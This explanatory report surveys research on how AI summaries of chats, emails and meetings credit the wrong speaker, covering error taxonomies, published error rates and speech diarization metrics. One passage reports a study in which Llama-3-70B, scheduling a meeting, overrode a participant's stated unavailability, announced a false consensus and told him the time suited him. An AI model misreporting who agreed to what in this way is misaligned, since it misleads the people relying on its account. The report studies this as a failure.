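# Who Said What, and When: How Reliably AI Summaries of Inboxes, Chats and Meetings Credit Their Sources

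## What does it take to report correctly who said what, and when?

AI assistants in email, chat and meeting software summarize conversations so that people can catch up without reading or hearing everything. The assistant is usually a large language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text and writes its answer piece by piece. Summarizing a conversation differs from summarizing an article because several people speak, pass on what others told them, disagree and change their minds, and the reader may act on what one of them said. The summary therefore has to preserve each statement's attribution, meaning who said it and when. A summary that credits a real statement to the wrong person contains a misattribution.

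Five messages from a workplace chat are enough to show most of the difficulties.

| No. | Time | Sender | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:02 | Priya | "Legal says we can't ship before the 14th." |
| 2 | 09:05 | Tom | "I can have the fix ready by Friday." |
| 3 | 09:07 | Priya | "Then let's plan the 14th." |
| 4 | 11:30 | Dana | "I never agreed to the 14th. Tom told me the 21st." |
| 5 | 15:10 | Tom | "Make it the 21st." |

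A faithful summary could run like this:

> At 09:02 Priya said that, according to Legal, the team can't ship before the 14th. Tom said the fix could be ready by Friday, and Priya proposed planning for the 14th. At 11:30 Dana denied ever agreeing to the 14th and said Tom had given the date as the 21st. At 15:10 Tom wrote that the date should be the 21st.

The summary also leaves out what the messages don't establish. It keeps "Friday" rather than giving a date, because the messages carry clock times but no dates. It doesn't report that the team agreed on the 21st, since neither Priya nor Dana answered Tom's last message. Nor does it present Tom as confirming Dana's account, because the 15:10 message fits that account but mentions no earlier conversation. It also avoids "he" and "she". *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for classifying errors in dialogue summaries,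 counts a guess at a speaker's gender as an error in its own right.

### Six ways to get the thread wrong

| Failure | Example | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped speaker | "Tom proposed planning for the 14th." | Priya proposed it. |
| Lost reported speech | "Priya ruled out shipping before the 14th." | Priya was passing on Legal's position. |
| Wrong owner of a commitment | "Tom said that Priya can have the fix ready by Friday." | Tom was speaking about Tom's own work. |
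| Speaker's claim stated as fact | "Tom had told Dana the 21st." | The thread has only Dana's word for it. |
| Superseded decision given as current | "The team plans to ship on the 14th." | Tom changed the date at 15:10. |
| Dropped objection | "Priya proposed the 14th, and Tom later changed it to the 21st." | Dana's denial is gone. |

The names and dates in these sentences all come from the thread, so a reader who skipped the original has little reason to suspect any of them. Reported speech is one person's account of what another said. If a summary omits that Priya was reporting Legal's view, a colleague who wants an earlier release will argue with her, even though conceding the point won't change Legal's mind. If a summary names the wrong owner, Priya is left with a deadline that only Tom agreed to.

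Some of the six have close equivalents in DIAL-SUMMER. Ramnath and colleagues call a swapped speaker "speaker misattribution", and a dropped objection is one kind of "missed turn", a contribution that the summary leaves out altogether. The wrong owner is close to their "wrong linking", in which a summary joins details that don't belong together. A superseded decision fits less well, because their error for turns in the wrong order doesn't cover a summary that has the order right but stops too soon, at 09:07. The dialogues they annotated are between a person and an AI assistant, labelled "Human" and "Assistant". The definitions transfer easily to Priya, Tom and Dana, but error rates from two-party dialogues with fixed roles may not.

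A dropped objection can do more harm than its place at the bottom of a table suggests, because the sentence that remains may contain nothing false. A model can also drop an objection and invent agreement in its place. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had models arrange meetings among simulated participants. In one exchange, Llama-3-70B, an older model, proposed Wednesday at 10:30 to a group of six. Four accepted. Oliver offered 11:00 or 13:00 instead. Rupert, who had system maintenance to do, answered that 10:30 "just isn't possible for me" and that only 11:00 or 14:00 would work. The model then announced a consensus on 10:30, told Rupert that the time suited him too, and listed all six as attending. Its task was scheduling rather than summarizing, but its closing report to the group summarized who had agreed to what, and was wrong about two of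 the six.

### Faithfulness and truth

A summary is faithful when it agrees with its source text, but the thread usually doesn't show whether that text is true. Suppose Tom never mentioned the 21st to Dana. "Dana reported hearing the 21st from Tom" would still describe the thread accurately, while "Tom had told Dana the 21st" would be false, and the reader couldn't tell from the summary. "Legal has approved the 14th" would be unfaithful even if it happened to be true, because Priya wrote only that Legal would not allow anything earlier.

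Ramnath and colleagues define viewpoint distortion as presenting what a speaker said as an established fact. Their remedy is to write every sentence from the speakers' point of view, so that the summary doesn't repeat a speaker's mistake or lie as fact. They apply this strictly. In one example, an assistant tells a user that it is looking up a steak recipe, and they mark "The assistant began looking up a recipe" as an error because the summarizer can't know whether any search took place. The definition also covers what speakers say they are going to do.

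Read literally, that would rule out the familiar list of action items in meeting notes. "Tom: fix ready by Friday" reports as settled what Tom only called possible. But few readers want "said that" in every line, and Ramnath and colleagues treat viewpoint distortion as a subjective error, acceptable when little is at stake and a problem when, for example, a bank's agent is talking to a client. In the thread, the action item does little harm as long as nobody disputes Friday and the reader can look up Tom's wording. But Dana's sentence describes Tom's conduct in the middle of a disagreement about it, so leaving out "Dana reported" presents Dana's side as fact.

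### The attributed claim

Five fields are enough to write down most attributed claims:

(source, owner, content, time, message)

The source is the person who made the statement, and the owner is the person the statement is about or binds. The content is what the source said. The time is the moment at which the source said it, and the last field points to the message, so that a reader can go and check. Dana's message holds two claims:

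- (Dana, Dana, never agreed to the 14th, 11:30, message 4)
- (Dana, Tom, told Dana the 21st, 11:30, message 4)

Dana is the source of both claims. The denial is about Dana, but the second claim is about Tom, and a summarizer that confuses source with owner will write that Tom named the 21st at 11:30, when Tom wrote nothing. The time field records when Dana wrote, and the thread doesn't show when Tom spoke to Dana. Tom may have named the 21st before nine o'clock and then said nothing about Priya's plan for the 14th, or may have changed plans and named it later in the morning. A summary that puts "Tom then told Dana the 21st" after Priya's proposal assumes the later conversation without evidence.

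*SPEAKERMEM-R1* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a very similar record in a memory system for group chats. In its example, "Alice believes that Bob has agreed", Alice is the source and Bob is the owner. When people talk about themselves, the source and owner are normally the same. The record adds three fields to the five above: the event it belongs to, the state of affairs it describes, and a scope, which marks the information as personal or as belonging to the group.

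When new information replaces old, their system adds a new record and links the old one to it, without overwriting the old one. For the superseded decision, the 14th would stay on file as Priya's proposal of 09:07, with a link forward to Tom's message of 15:10. A later query could then retrieve just the latest record, which is enough for someone booking the release, or the whole chain, which someone would need to understand why Dana is annoyed.

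The five fields do not fit every case. Message 1 is about Legal's position, but it binds the team, so whoever fills in the owner field needs a rule for choosing between them. Longer chains are harder to fit. If Priya wrote the next day that Dana says Tom promised the 21st, the claim would involve three people, and the tuple has places for two. The third would have to go into the content field, where that person's name is easier to lose.

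Writing claims down like this also shows how much of the thread a checker has to read. A checker can catch the swapped speaker from message 3 alone and the wrong owner from message 2 alone. "Priya proposed the 14th", presented as the current plan, matches message 3, so the checker has to read on to message 5 to find the error. Dana's denial is missing from the summary, so there is no sentence to check, and the checker has to start from the thread and look for how each message was summarized, if it was included.

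### How a conversation reaches the model

Chat software stores the sender, time and text of a message as separate items. A language model receives them as one long sequence of tokens, which are words and fragments of words. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a software library for running such models, explains that chat models, like other language models, continue a sequence of tokens.

An application prepares a list of entries, each with a role and content. A template then joins the entries into one string, separating them with special tokens that only the software can insert. Some of these tokens are role tags, which identify whether a stretch of text comes from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself. The common roles in Hugging Face's guide are user, assistant and system (for standing instructions on how the model should behave). The tokens vary by model, even between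 two chat models built on the same base, Mistral 7B. According to the guide, either model would perform far worse with the wrong set.

That list has no role for a particular person, such as Priya, and the large commercial interfaces are much the same. In Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the reference page for sending text to its Claude models, a message consists of a role and content. Anthropic trains the models on alternating user and assistant turns, and the interface merges consecutive user messages into a single turn. If an application sent the thread's five messages as separate user messages, they would therefore become one turn. If the application fetched the thread with a tool instead, it would return the result in a block of its own type, but still inside a user message.

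OpenAI's two interfaces differ in whether they have a separate field for a speaker's name. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, which documents the older interface, lists an optional name field that helps the model "differentiate between participants of the same role". The same page recommends the newer interface for new projects. OpenAI's *Create a model response*, which documents the newer interface, lists four roles for an input message (user, assistant, system or developer) but no name field. In *Dealing with multiple participants using the Responses API (message.name)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer with a group chat reported that the newer interface rejected the name as an unknown parameter.

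So the names usually go into the text, and several people share one user role. Yang and colleagues contrast this with a "native" format that would give each person a separate role, but none of the interfaces they tested offered one. They tried three ways of writing the names in: as a phrase with "says", as a name and a colon, and as a pair of tags around each person's words. In a test of whether models keep restricted information from people without permission to see it, results differed much less between these formats than between models. They did not test summaries, so this only suggests that punctuation is not the main problem there either.

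The application's programmer determines whether the model receives the speakers' names. Chat SDK, a toolkit for building chat software, has an option that puts the sender's username in brackets before each user message so that the model can tell speakers apart. Sample code that Slack offered developers in 2025 passes on only the text of each message and a role, "assistant" for a bot and "user" for anyone else. That is reasonable for a thread between one person and an assistant, which is what the code was meant for. On the example thread, it would give the model five user messages without senders' names or times. Nothing would show who wrote "I can have the fix ready by Friday" or which messages came from Tom, even though Dana's message mentions him.

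Names written into the text can also be faked, because "Tom:" at the start of a line is a few ordinary tokens to the model, and any participant can type them. Experiments can test how a model weighs such cues against role tags when it works out who wrote a passage.

### Email, chat and meetings

An email's headers give the sender, recipients and date for the message as a whole, but the body often includes other people's words. A reply may quote the message it answers, which may quote an earlier one, and a forward consists largely of text the sender did not write. If Dana forwards a note from Tom, the header names Dana as the sender, even though Tom wrote the note. A summarizer has to work out where each person's words begin and end, and the only signs may be an indent or a line such as "On Tuesday Tom wrote".

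Chat platforms have tidier records, because each message belongs to an account and a reply can carry a link to the message it answers. Slack's *Retrieve a thread of messages posted to a conversation* describes how a program can get a thread by giving the channel and the timestamp of an existing message. The reply link matters most for short messages such as "Make it the 21st", which in a busy channel could refer to a release, a dinner or an appointment.

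Emails and chat messages identify their senders, but a meeting recording is only sound. Speech recognition turns the sound into text, and diarization divides the recording by speaker, giving each stretch a label such as "Speaker 2". Software then has to match each label to the right words and, for the notes to be useful, to a person. The system in *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* (2026) matches speakers to the transcript by timing alone, and the paper suggests that a language model could later repair the remaining errors from context. *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (2025) describes a system that lets participants correct the labels. A language model writes one short sentence for each speaker label, and when a participant points out that B, not A, said something, the system turns the correction into a pair of labels, the wrong one and the right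 one.

Until someone makes that correction, every later step uses the wrong name. If the five messages had been spoken, and the software had labelled Dana's "I never agreed to the 14th" as Tom's, a summary could follow the transcript exactly and still report that Tom had objected.

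## How often do summaries of written conversations credit the wrong speaker?

A summary of a written chat can name the wrong person even though the chat software has recorded every sender. Researchers have counted these mistakes by hand since about 2021, but usually in categories that include other errors, so most published figures are only upper limits on misattribution. These limits range from about a tenth to half of summaries, depending on the model, the conversations and what the category includes. The newest figure, 24%, comes from conversations between just two speakers.

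### Why summaries mix people up

People in a conversation write "I" and "you", and a summary has to replace those words with names. The right name depends on who sent the message, which the sentence itself often doesn't show. In *CONFIT*, a study of errors in chat summaries, Tang, Nair and colleagues (2021) identify first-person pronouns as a difficulty specific to dialogue, because a model that fails to track who is speaking can't identify whom "I" refers to. In the example thread, Dana writes "I never agreed to the 14th. Tom told me the 21st." Both "I" and "me" mean Dana, but the only name in the message is Tom's.

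"We" is harder, because the model also has to identify who belongs to the group. In one of the chats that Tang, Nair and colleagues discuss, Hannah asks Amanda for Betty's number. Amanda can't find it and suggests asking Larry, who "called her last time we were at the park together". BART, a summarization model from around 2020, wrote "Larry called her last time they were at the park." Amanda's "we" includes Amanda, but the summary's "they" reads as Larry and Betty, which leaves Amanda out. "Her" is also unclear, because the summary's previous sentence mentions both Amanda and Betty.

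A model can also copy the pronouns without converting them. Zhu, Qi and Lau (2023), in *Annotating and Detecting Fine-grained Factual Errors for Dialogue Summarization*, saw this in models given extra training on meeting transcripts. The models tended to copy large chunks of the transcript into the summary, pronouns included, but left out the context a reader would need to work out whom the pronouns referred to.

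A summary can also credit the wrong speaker when it merges statements made several messages apart under one grammatical subject. Suppose a model shortens the second and third messages of the thread to "Tom said the fix could be ready by Friday and proposed planning for the 14th." Both statements are in the thread, but the second verb has no subject of its own, so the sentence attributes Priya's proposal to Tom. In *TofuEval*, Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues (2024) found more errors in summaries of broadcast interviews than in summaries of city council meetings. One possible reason they suggest, but did not test, is that the interviews spread the information on a topic more evenly over the conversation, so the models had to combine more turns.

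Similar names presumably make wrong credits more common. If a thread had a Dana and a Dan, or two Toms, a model could credit one with the other's words without writing anything that looks odd. Researchers' error categories would count this mistake with every other wrong name, so the published rates don't show how often it happens.

### Counting the errors by hand

Much of the research on chat summaries uses SAMSum, a corpus that Bogdan Gliwa and three colleagues released in 2019. Linguists wrote its 16,369 English chats, and language experts wrote a summary of each. The chats average about eleven messages, and three quarters have only two participants.

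Researchers usually graded a model's summaries with ROUGE, which counts the words and word sequences a summary shares with a human-written reference. ROUGE barely detects swapped speakers. In an example from *CONFIT*, the reference is "Mohit asked Darlene about the test" and the model's version is "Darlene asked Mohit about the test". The two sentences contain the same six words, so the reversed one gets a perfect score on the version of ROUGE that compares single words. On the version that compares pairs of neighbouring words, two of the five pairs still match. A correct paraphrase, such as "Mohit had a question for Darlene about the test", would score lower on single words than the reversal.

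Tang, Nair and colleagues instead had people read the summaries, and sorted the errors into eight types. One type, "wrong reference", covers pronouns that refer to the wrong person or to nobody, and the use of one person's name in place of another's. In an initial check of 19 chats and four models, wrong references and missing information together made up about 45% of all errors. The researchers then checked summaries of 100 SAMSum chats and found at least one wrong reference in 25% of those by Pegasus, 37% by BART and 46% by T5, three summarization models of the same generation. For 20 four-person meetings from the AMI corpus, a collection of recorded and transcribed meetings, the shares were 35% each for Pegasus and BART and 50% for T5.

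With only 20 meetings, a single summary moves the rate by five points, so the higher figures don't establish that meetings are harder than chats. Six of the seven annotators also wrote the study, although they didn't know which model had written which summary. The larger problem here is that the category includes errors other than crediting the wrong speaker. In one chat, someone has crashed into a red Honda just like Mike's, and T5's summary called it "his red Honda", as if it were Mike's. The annotators counted this as a reference error, although it doesn't credit Mike with anyone else's words. The 25% to 46% are therefore upper limits on how often the chat summaries swapped speakers, and the real rate was probably lower.

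Other researchers used error categories from research on news articles, where there are no speakers to swap. *QMSum* (2021) introduced a set of meeting transcripts with questions about them. Graduate students checked 100 model-written answers for that paper and found that 74 contained facts that didn't match the meeting, but that figure includes every kind of factual error. To build a dataset called DiaSumFact, Zhu and colleagues collected 475 summaries by six models, covering 60 SAMSum chats and 60 QMSum meetings, and had pairs of annotators label 1,340 sentences by type of error. They found errors in a third of the sentences about chats and 42% of those about meetings.

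The annotators found 555 errors. The largest group, 256, were "entity errors", in which the subject or object of a sentence is wrong. Examples are "Vanessa is waiting at the airport" when Lucas is the one waiting, and a sentence that has Frank going mushroom picking when the plan was horse racing. Another 62 were "coreference errors", in which a pronoun or similar expression refers to the wrong thing or to nothing. A misattribution could fall into either group. If someone else made the proposal, "Tom proposed planning for the 14th" would be an entity error, while "He proposed planning for the 14th", straight after a sentence about Tom, would be a coreference error. Swapped speakers can therefore account for at most 318 of the 555 errors, but the totals don't show the exact number.

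Two other results from DiaSumFact affect how far such counts can be trusted. Two variants of BART had better ROUGE scores than the original but wrote more sentences with factual errors, which confirms that ROUGE is a poor guide to faithfulness. The annotators also disagreed a good deal before they met to settle their differences. Their agreement on the type of error ranged from 0.25 to 0.44 across the six pairs, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Reference Matters* (2023) applied a similar annotation scheme to a larger set of 4,000 pairs of a short dialogue and a summary, and again recorded entity and coreference errors separately.

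### Large language models and longer conversations

Almost all of these summaries came from small, specialized models. Ramprasad, Ferracane and Lipton noted in *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (2024) that most evaluation of dialogue summaries had so far focused on models based on BART.

TofuEval tested large language models on conversations among larger groups. Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues chose 50 interviews from the broadcasters NPR and CNN and 50 city council meetings, each 800 to 1,200 words long and with about five speakers. GPT-3.5 and four smaller open models wrote short summaries on three topics from each conversation, and professional linguistic annotators judged 3,966 sentences. One of their error types, "mis-referencing", attaches a property or event from the conversation to the wrong entity. Again, the entity need not be a person. In the paper's example, the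 summary attributes to the current fleet something the speaker said about its replacement.

Every mis-referenced sentence also counts as factually inconsistent, so the misattribution rate can't be higher than the overall error rate. On the main topics of a conversation, GPT-3.5 made factual errors in 8.8% of its sentences about interviews and 4.4% of those about council meetings. Of its summaries on these topics, 22.2% of those about interviews and 10.9% of those about council meetings contained at least one error. The four open models made errors in between 14% and 29% of their sentences on main topics.

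TofuEval also added an error type called "stating opinion as fact", which is similar to viewpoint distortion. In the example, a summary reports that airlines "have forfeited the right to self-regulate", which was the opinion of one interviewee, Trippler. A count of swapped names would not include this error, because the summary leaves his name out rather than giving a wrong one.

For meetings, *What's under the hood* (2024) added attribution to the definition, with an error type for statements, opinions or actions credited to the wrong participants, or reported without naming them. Kirstein, Ruas and Gipp (2024), in *What's Wrong?*, refined that scheme into nine error types and used them to annotate 200 meeting summaries, a set called QMSum Mistake. Most of the meetings are staged business meetings with four participants. The rest are academic meetings and parliamentary sessions, the latter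 averaging 34 speakers. Five models wrote the summaries, among them GPT-3.5 and Phi-3 mini, a small model from Microsoft. The relevant error type, coreference, covers failing to identify whom or what a reference means, misattributing a statement, and omitting a mention the reader needs.

Kirstein and colleagues give two figures for coreference errors that are hard to reconcile. The 2024 version compares an automatic error detector with a rule that marks every summary as containing an error. For coreference, that rule is right on 19% of the 200 summaries, so 38 of them contained such an error. The conference version, Kirstein, Ruas and Gipp (2025), lists 153 "occurrences". If these are summaries, the rate is 77%. If they are individual errors, the 38 summaries averaged about four each. That is possible, but the same reading fails for another error type, for which the conference version lists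 fewer occurrences than the 2024 version has affected summaries. The 19% has better support, because a second table in the 2024 version, restricted to summaries with errors, also leads to 38. It still doesn't show how often these errors normally occur, since the researchers deliberately included 31 error-free summaries as a control.

The older, specialized models seem to have made most of these errors. Kirstein and colleagues report that these models tended towards severe mistakes such as coreference errors, while the large language models made subtler ones, such as including irrelevant material. They print one summary by each of the five models, and only the one by DialogLED, a specialized model, is labelled as having a coreference error. It contains the sentence "Industrial Designer introduced the group as the project manager." Annotators agreed less about what counts as a coreference error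 than about most other error types (0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect, against 0.89 for repetition).

### The 2026 figures

DIAL-SUMMER treats swapped speakers as a separate category of error. Ramnath and colleagues picked 200 conversations of four or more turns from an Anthropic test set in which people chat with an AI assistant, look for information or ask for help with a decision. Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta model with downloadable weights, wrote the summaries, with instructions to be faithful and concise and to cover all the key topics. Two in-house annotators checked every summary for ten types of error, and the researchers resolved disagreements. They removed eight poor items, leaving 192 summaries with 835 sentences in total.

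Of these summaries, 24% had at least one dialogue-level error, meaning an error about the speakers or the turns, and 62% had at least one hallucination in the content of a turn. Viewpoint distortion occurred in 20.8%. The 24% can't include missed turns, which alone occurred in 29.7%, so it evidently covers only what Ramnath and colleagues classify as hallucinations. At the dialogue level, these are a wrong order of turns, a swapped speaker, and an assumption about a speaker's identity. The last never occurred, which the researchers attribute to the neutral labels "Human" and "Assistant" and to the quality of the summarizer.

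The paper charts the frequency of every error, but its text gives no percentage for speaker misattribution. It reports that most types of hallucination error each appeared in roughly 15 to 30% of summaries. The 24% figure means that at most about 46 of the 192 summaries credited the wrong speaker, and fewer did if some of the 46 only had turns in the wrong order. A misattribution typically affected one sentence of a summary, so at most about one sentence in eighteen credited the wrong speaker.

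Putting turns in the wrong order is also an attribution error, because it changes when somebody said something. One person in the data asked for fun shows to watch in the morning. The assistant suggested three, including *Last Man Standing*, and the person then explained that they had meant talk shows and the like. Llama's summary moved this explanation into the original question, which makes the assistant look as if it had ignored a clear request. Ramnath and colleagues saw many cases of this kind. In an office thread, the same error could make a colleague appear to have disregarded an instruction that arrived an hour later.

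Viewpoint distortion tended to come at the start of a summary, because many people began by explaining why they were asking, and the summarizer repeated the explanation as fact. Invented material came mostly at the end, where the summarizer often added a comment on what a speaker was trying to convey.

Swapped speakers turned up mostly in the middle of summaries, but this is weak evidence that the middle is more prone to them. The summaries average just over four sentences, and in a summary of four or five sentences, Ramnath and colleagues count everything except the first and last as the middle. Errors scattered at random would land there at least half the time. Without the exact share of errors in each part, a reader has no strong reason to check the middle more closely than the rest.

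Set side by side, the studies differ in almost everything that could affect the rate:

| Study | Conversations | Summarizers | What the figure counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang, Nair and colleagues | Chats, mostly between two people | BART, Pegasus, T5 | Wrong names and pronouns for people | 25–46% of summaries |
| Zhu and colleagues | Chats and meetings | Six models, including an early GPT-3 | Wrong subjects, objects and references | At most 24% of sentences |
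| Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues | Interviews and council meetings, about five speakers | GPT-3.5 (best of five) | All factual errors, main topics only | 4.4–8.8% of sentences |
| Kirstein and colleagues | Meetings, mostly with four to six speakers | Five models, including GPT-3.5 | Unclear references, misattributions and missing mentions | 19% of summaries |
| Ramnath and colleagues | A person and an AI assistant | Llama-3.3-70B | Swapped speakers and wrong order of turns | 24% of summaries |

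The last column can't be read as a trend, because the category changes from row to row and a long summary has more chances to contain an error than a single sentence does. Llama's 24% doesn't mean it was worse than the older models, whose figure was 19%.

Llama's task was also easy in one respect, because what the two speakers write usually shows which one is speaking. One asks for a recipe, for example, and the other offers to look it up. A summarizer could assign most sentences correctly without reading the speaker labels. Priya and Tom, however, are colleagues with the same kind of job, and either could have written "Then let's plan the 14th." In a thread like theirs, the label is often the only evidence of who is speaking, and a third or fourth participant adds more wrong names to choose from.

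The age of the model has the opposite effect. Llama 3.3 dates from December 2024, and an assistant built on one of the much stronger models released since may well swap speakers less often in a similar conversation. These figures can't show how the two effects balance in a busy group chat, because the larger groups in the table all had older summarizers and the newest summarizer was tested only on two-person conversations.

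## How do speech recognition errors change the names in meeting notes?

A meeting transcript can contain the wrong name before the summarizer starts, because software has to infer the speaker labels from the sound. The transcript rarely shows that a label is wrong.

When everyone joins a call from their own device, the meeting software can keep a separate audio stream for each account, which leaves little doubt about who is speaking. If several people share a room and a microphone, the software has to tell them apart by voice, which is harder. Most of the research concerns shared rooms.

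### From sound to names

Suppose Priya, Tom and Dana discuss the release date around a table with one microphone. Producing notes with names takes about seven steps, though some systems change the order or combine several steps in one model.

The software first finds the parts of the recording that contain speech. If it misses a quiet "no" from Dana, the word never reaches the transcript, and the summarizer can only infer it if somebody reacts, for example by asking Dana why not. The software can also add words that nobody said. In *Speaker-attributed meeting transcription refinement with constrained open-weight language models*, Deonise, Coconu and colleagues (2026) show Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, inventing text during short pauses. The invented words then appear under somebody's label.

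The next step is to separate overlapping voices. In *Who Spoke What When?*, Tawara, Cornell and colleagues (2026) compared several current transcription systems, including VibeVoice, which is built on a language model. When people talked at the same time, VibeVoice often transcribed the dominant speaker and dropped the others, especially short responses. If Dana says "no" while Tom is talking, the transcript could omit her objection without marking the gap.

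The software then groups the stretches of speech by voice, ideally with one person per group. It usually has to estimate how many people are present. If the estimate is too low, two people end up under one label, and if it is too high, one person's words are split between several. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (Cornell, Boeddeker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed two international transcription competitions and found that counting errors compound through the later steps. Voxtral, another model that Tawara and colleagues tested, counted more than 50 speakers at some four-person dinner parties. A summarizer might detect an error like that, but not one that merges two colleagues into a single plausible speaker.

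A speaker label can also switch to a different person during a meeting. Li, Tian and Watanabe (2026), in *Speech Language Models for Full-Meeting Speaker Diarization*, built a diarization model that processes a recording in 30-second windows, so "Speaker 1" in one window could be a different person in the next. Over whole meetings from the AMI corpus, speaker confusion amounted to 48.7% of speech time. Adding a step that compared voices across windows reduced this to 6.9%.

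Transcription adds wrong words. Tawara and colleagues report that one of the best systems in a recent competition turned "it is lovely" into "it is not". A language model can repair some errors from context. If "Tom told me the 21st" came out as "Mom told me the 21st", a good summarizer would probably write "Tom". But "we can ship before the 14th" reads as naturally as "we can't ship before the 14th", so if the transcript confused the two, the summary would have Priya reporting the opposite of what Legal said.

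If transcription and diarization run separately, the software matches words to speakers by time, so small timing errors put words under the neighbouring label. Diarizing first avoids this but can cut words off at the edge of a segment, as Vispute, Mishra and Saxena (2026) point out in *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* Software can also misplace an entire turn. *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* describes short remarks that end up in the same segment as another speaker's longer turn, even though the short remark may contain the key point. The summarizer could detect this if the transcript showed Priya asking "Can you have it ready by Friday?" and then answering herself, "Yes, I can." But if Tom's "I can have the fix ready by Friday" appeared under Priya's name, it would look normal.

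At first, the transcript labels speakers only as "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2". The names come from another source, such as the calendar invitation, stored voice profiles or the conversation itself ("Thanks, Tom"). An invitation lists only the people expected to attend, so if a colleague takes Dana's place, software that relies on the list may credit Dana with everything the colleague says. The summarizer could catch this only if somebody used the colleague's name. It can also add attribution errors of its own, which occur even when the transcript identifies every speaker correctly.

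### Measuring wrong words and wrong speakers

Word error rate, the usual measure of transcription quality, is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words actually spoken. It doesn't account for who spoke them. Word diarization error rate measures the share of recognized words with the wrong speaker label.

A third measure, cpWER (concatenated minimum-permutation word error rate), combines the two kinds of error. It joins all the words under each label into one text and compares these texts with what each person really said. Because "Speaker 1" could be anybody, it tries every way of matching labels to people and keeps the one with the fewest errors:

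cpWER = fewest (wrong + missing + extra words) over all matchings ÷ reference words

Suppose Priya and Tom say 20 words each in a conversation. The software transcribes all 40 words correctly but puts Tom's eight-word turn, "I can have the fix ready by Friday", under Priya's label.

| Speaker | Words spoken | Words under the speaker's label | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | 20 | 28 | 8 extra |
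| Tom | 20 | 12 | 8 missing |

The word error rate is 0 because every word is transcribed correctly, but eight of the 40 words (20%) have the wrong speaker label. The cpWER is 16/40, or 40%, because each of those eight words counts twice, once as extra for Priya and once as missing for Tom. The notes attribute Tom's promise of a fix by Friday to Priya.

A cpWER of 40% could also come from 16 misheard words in a 40-word transcript with every speaker label correct, and notes based on that transcript might name everyone correctly. The measure also gives every word the same weight, so errors in eight words of small talk raise the score as much as errors in an eight-word promise.

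cpWER, an error rate for transcripts with several speakers, doesn't test whether the names are right. If the software called Tom "Priya" and Priya "Tom" throughout a meeting, cpWER would match the labels the other way round and count no errors for the swap, although the notes would credit each person's statements to the other. Published cpWER figures therefore show how well software keeps voices apart, but not whether it gives them the right names.

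### Results from meetings

Deonise and colleagues tested a pipeline of freely available tools on 143 AMI meetings, nearly all with four participants. Pyannote, a diarization toolkit, divided each recording by speaker, and a small version of Whisper transcribed the pieces. The diarization error rate was 16%. This rate is the total duration of missed speech, falsely detected speech and speech assigned to the wrong person, as a share of speech time. The word error rate was 80.2% and the cpWER was 79.0%.

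Adding speakers to the measure lowers the error, probably because plain word error rate puts everyone's words into one sequence and penalizes overlapping remarks that come out in a different order, while cpWER compares each person's words separately. With so many wrong words, neither figure is much use for judging the labels. About 9% of the time under a typical label belonged to someone other than that label's main speaker, or to nobody, which is a better guide to the labels' accuracy.

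An error rate near 80% is unusually high for AMI. Cornell and colleagues put the best speaker-attributed word error rates for the corpus at somewhat above 20%. In *M3-SLU* (Kwon, Kang and colleagues, 2025), a pipeline with a larger version of Whisper and a different diarization tool had a cpWER of 37.7% on AMI excerpts.

Deonise and colleagues also tried having a language model repair the speaker labels from context, as *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* suggests. They told small Qwen models to change only the labels and to keep the original label when in doubt. The text was standardized before scoring, and the cpWER without repair was about 52%. Even the best model raised it to about 58%, and the smallest cut the transcripts to about a third of their length, despite instructions not to remove any words. With a filter that rejected heavily altered output, the cpWER was about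 51%, hardly better than without repair. A much larger model might do better, but these results give little reason to count on this kind of repair.

#### Overlapping speech

Diarization does worst when people talk over each other. In Li and colleagues' results on AMI, the error rate was 12.3% when one person was speaking and 46.0% when several were. Most of the difference came from missed speech, which rose from 4.4% to 36.7%, while confusion between speakers rose only from 6.0% to 9.2%. Overlapping speech is therefore more likely to be missing from the notes than credited to the wrong speaker.

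*Building a Production Greek-English Speech Recognizer* (2026) reports a similar result for transcription. On overlapping speech from AMI, the recognizer deleted close to 40% of the words and recovered only about 18% of those from the speaker it picked up second. Overlap made up only 3.2% of the meeting audio in the report's own data, so it had little effect on the whole transcript. In NOTSOFAR, a set of recorded office meetings, about 30% of the speech overlaps.

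Tawara and colleagues used NOTSOFAR and two other sets of recordings to compare systems. A lower cpWER is better:

| System | Interviews, 2 speakers | Office meetings, 3–7 speakers | Dinner parties, 4 speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTT pipeline, several microphones | 15.0% | 14.5% | 23.6% |
| DiCoW pipeline, one microphone | 14.5% | 23.2% | 34.0% |
| VibeVoice, one microphone | 16.0% | 35.8% | 68.8% |
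| Gemini 3.0 Flash, one microphone | 58.3% | 39.1% | 91.2% |

VibeVoice almost matches the pipelines in two-person interviews but falls well behind them elsewhere. Tawara and colleagues trace about 90% of the errors in the office meetings to segments with overlapping speech, although only 32% of segments contain any. This comparison exaggerates the effect, because those segments contain three quarters of the words. The difference is still large relative to the number of words, with DiCoW's error rate at 29.0% in segments with overlap and 7.8% in the others.

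Overlapping speech is also linked to more errors in small conversations. In *The SLT 2026 SmartGlasses Challenge* (2026), the average error in two-person dialogues rose from 8.6% in recordings with little overlap to 14.2% in those with the most, on a related measure that counts characters.

It is less clear whether large groups are harder in themselves. Errors in the office meetings rose with the number of speakers, but larger groups also talked over each other more, and Tawara and colleagues didn't separate the two effects. The NTT pipeline, which uses several microphones to separate the voices before transcribing them, did as well in the office meetings as in the interviews. Better equipment can apparently offset much of the difficulty of a larger group.

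#### Accents

Studies consistently find that speech recognition is less accurate for non-native speakers and regional accents, according to *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025). *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) cites evidence that Whisper is more accurate for North American accents than for British or Australian ones.

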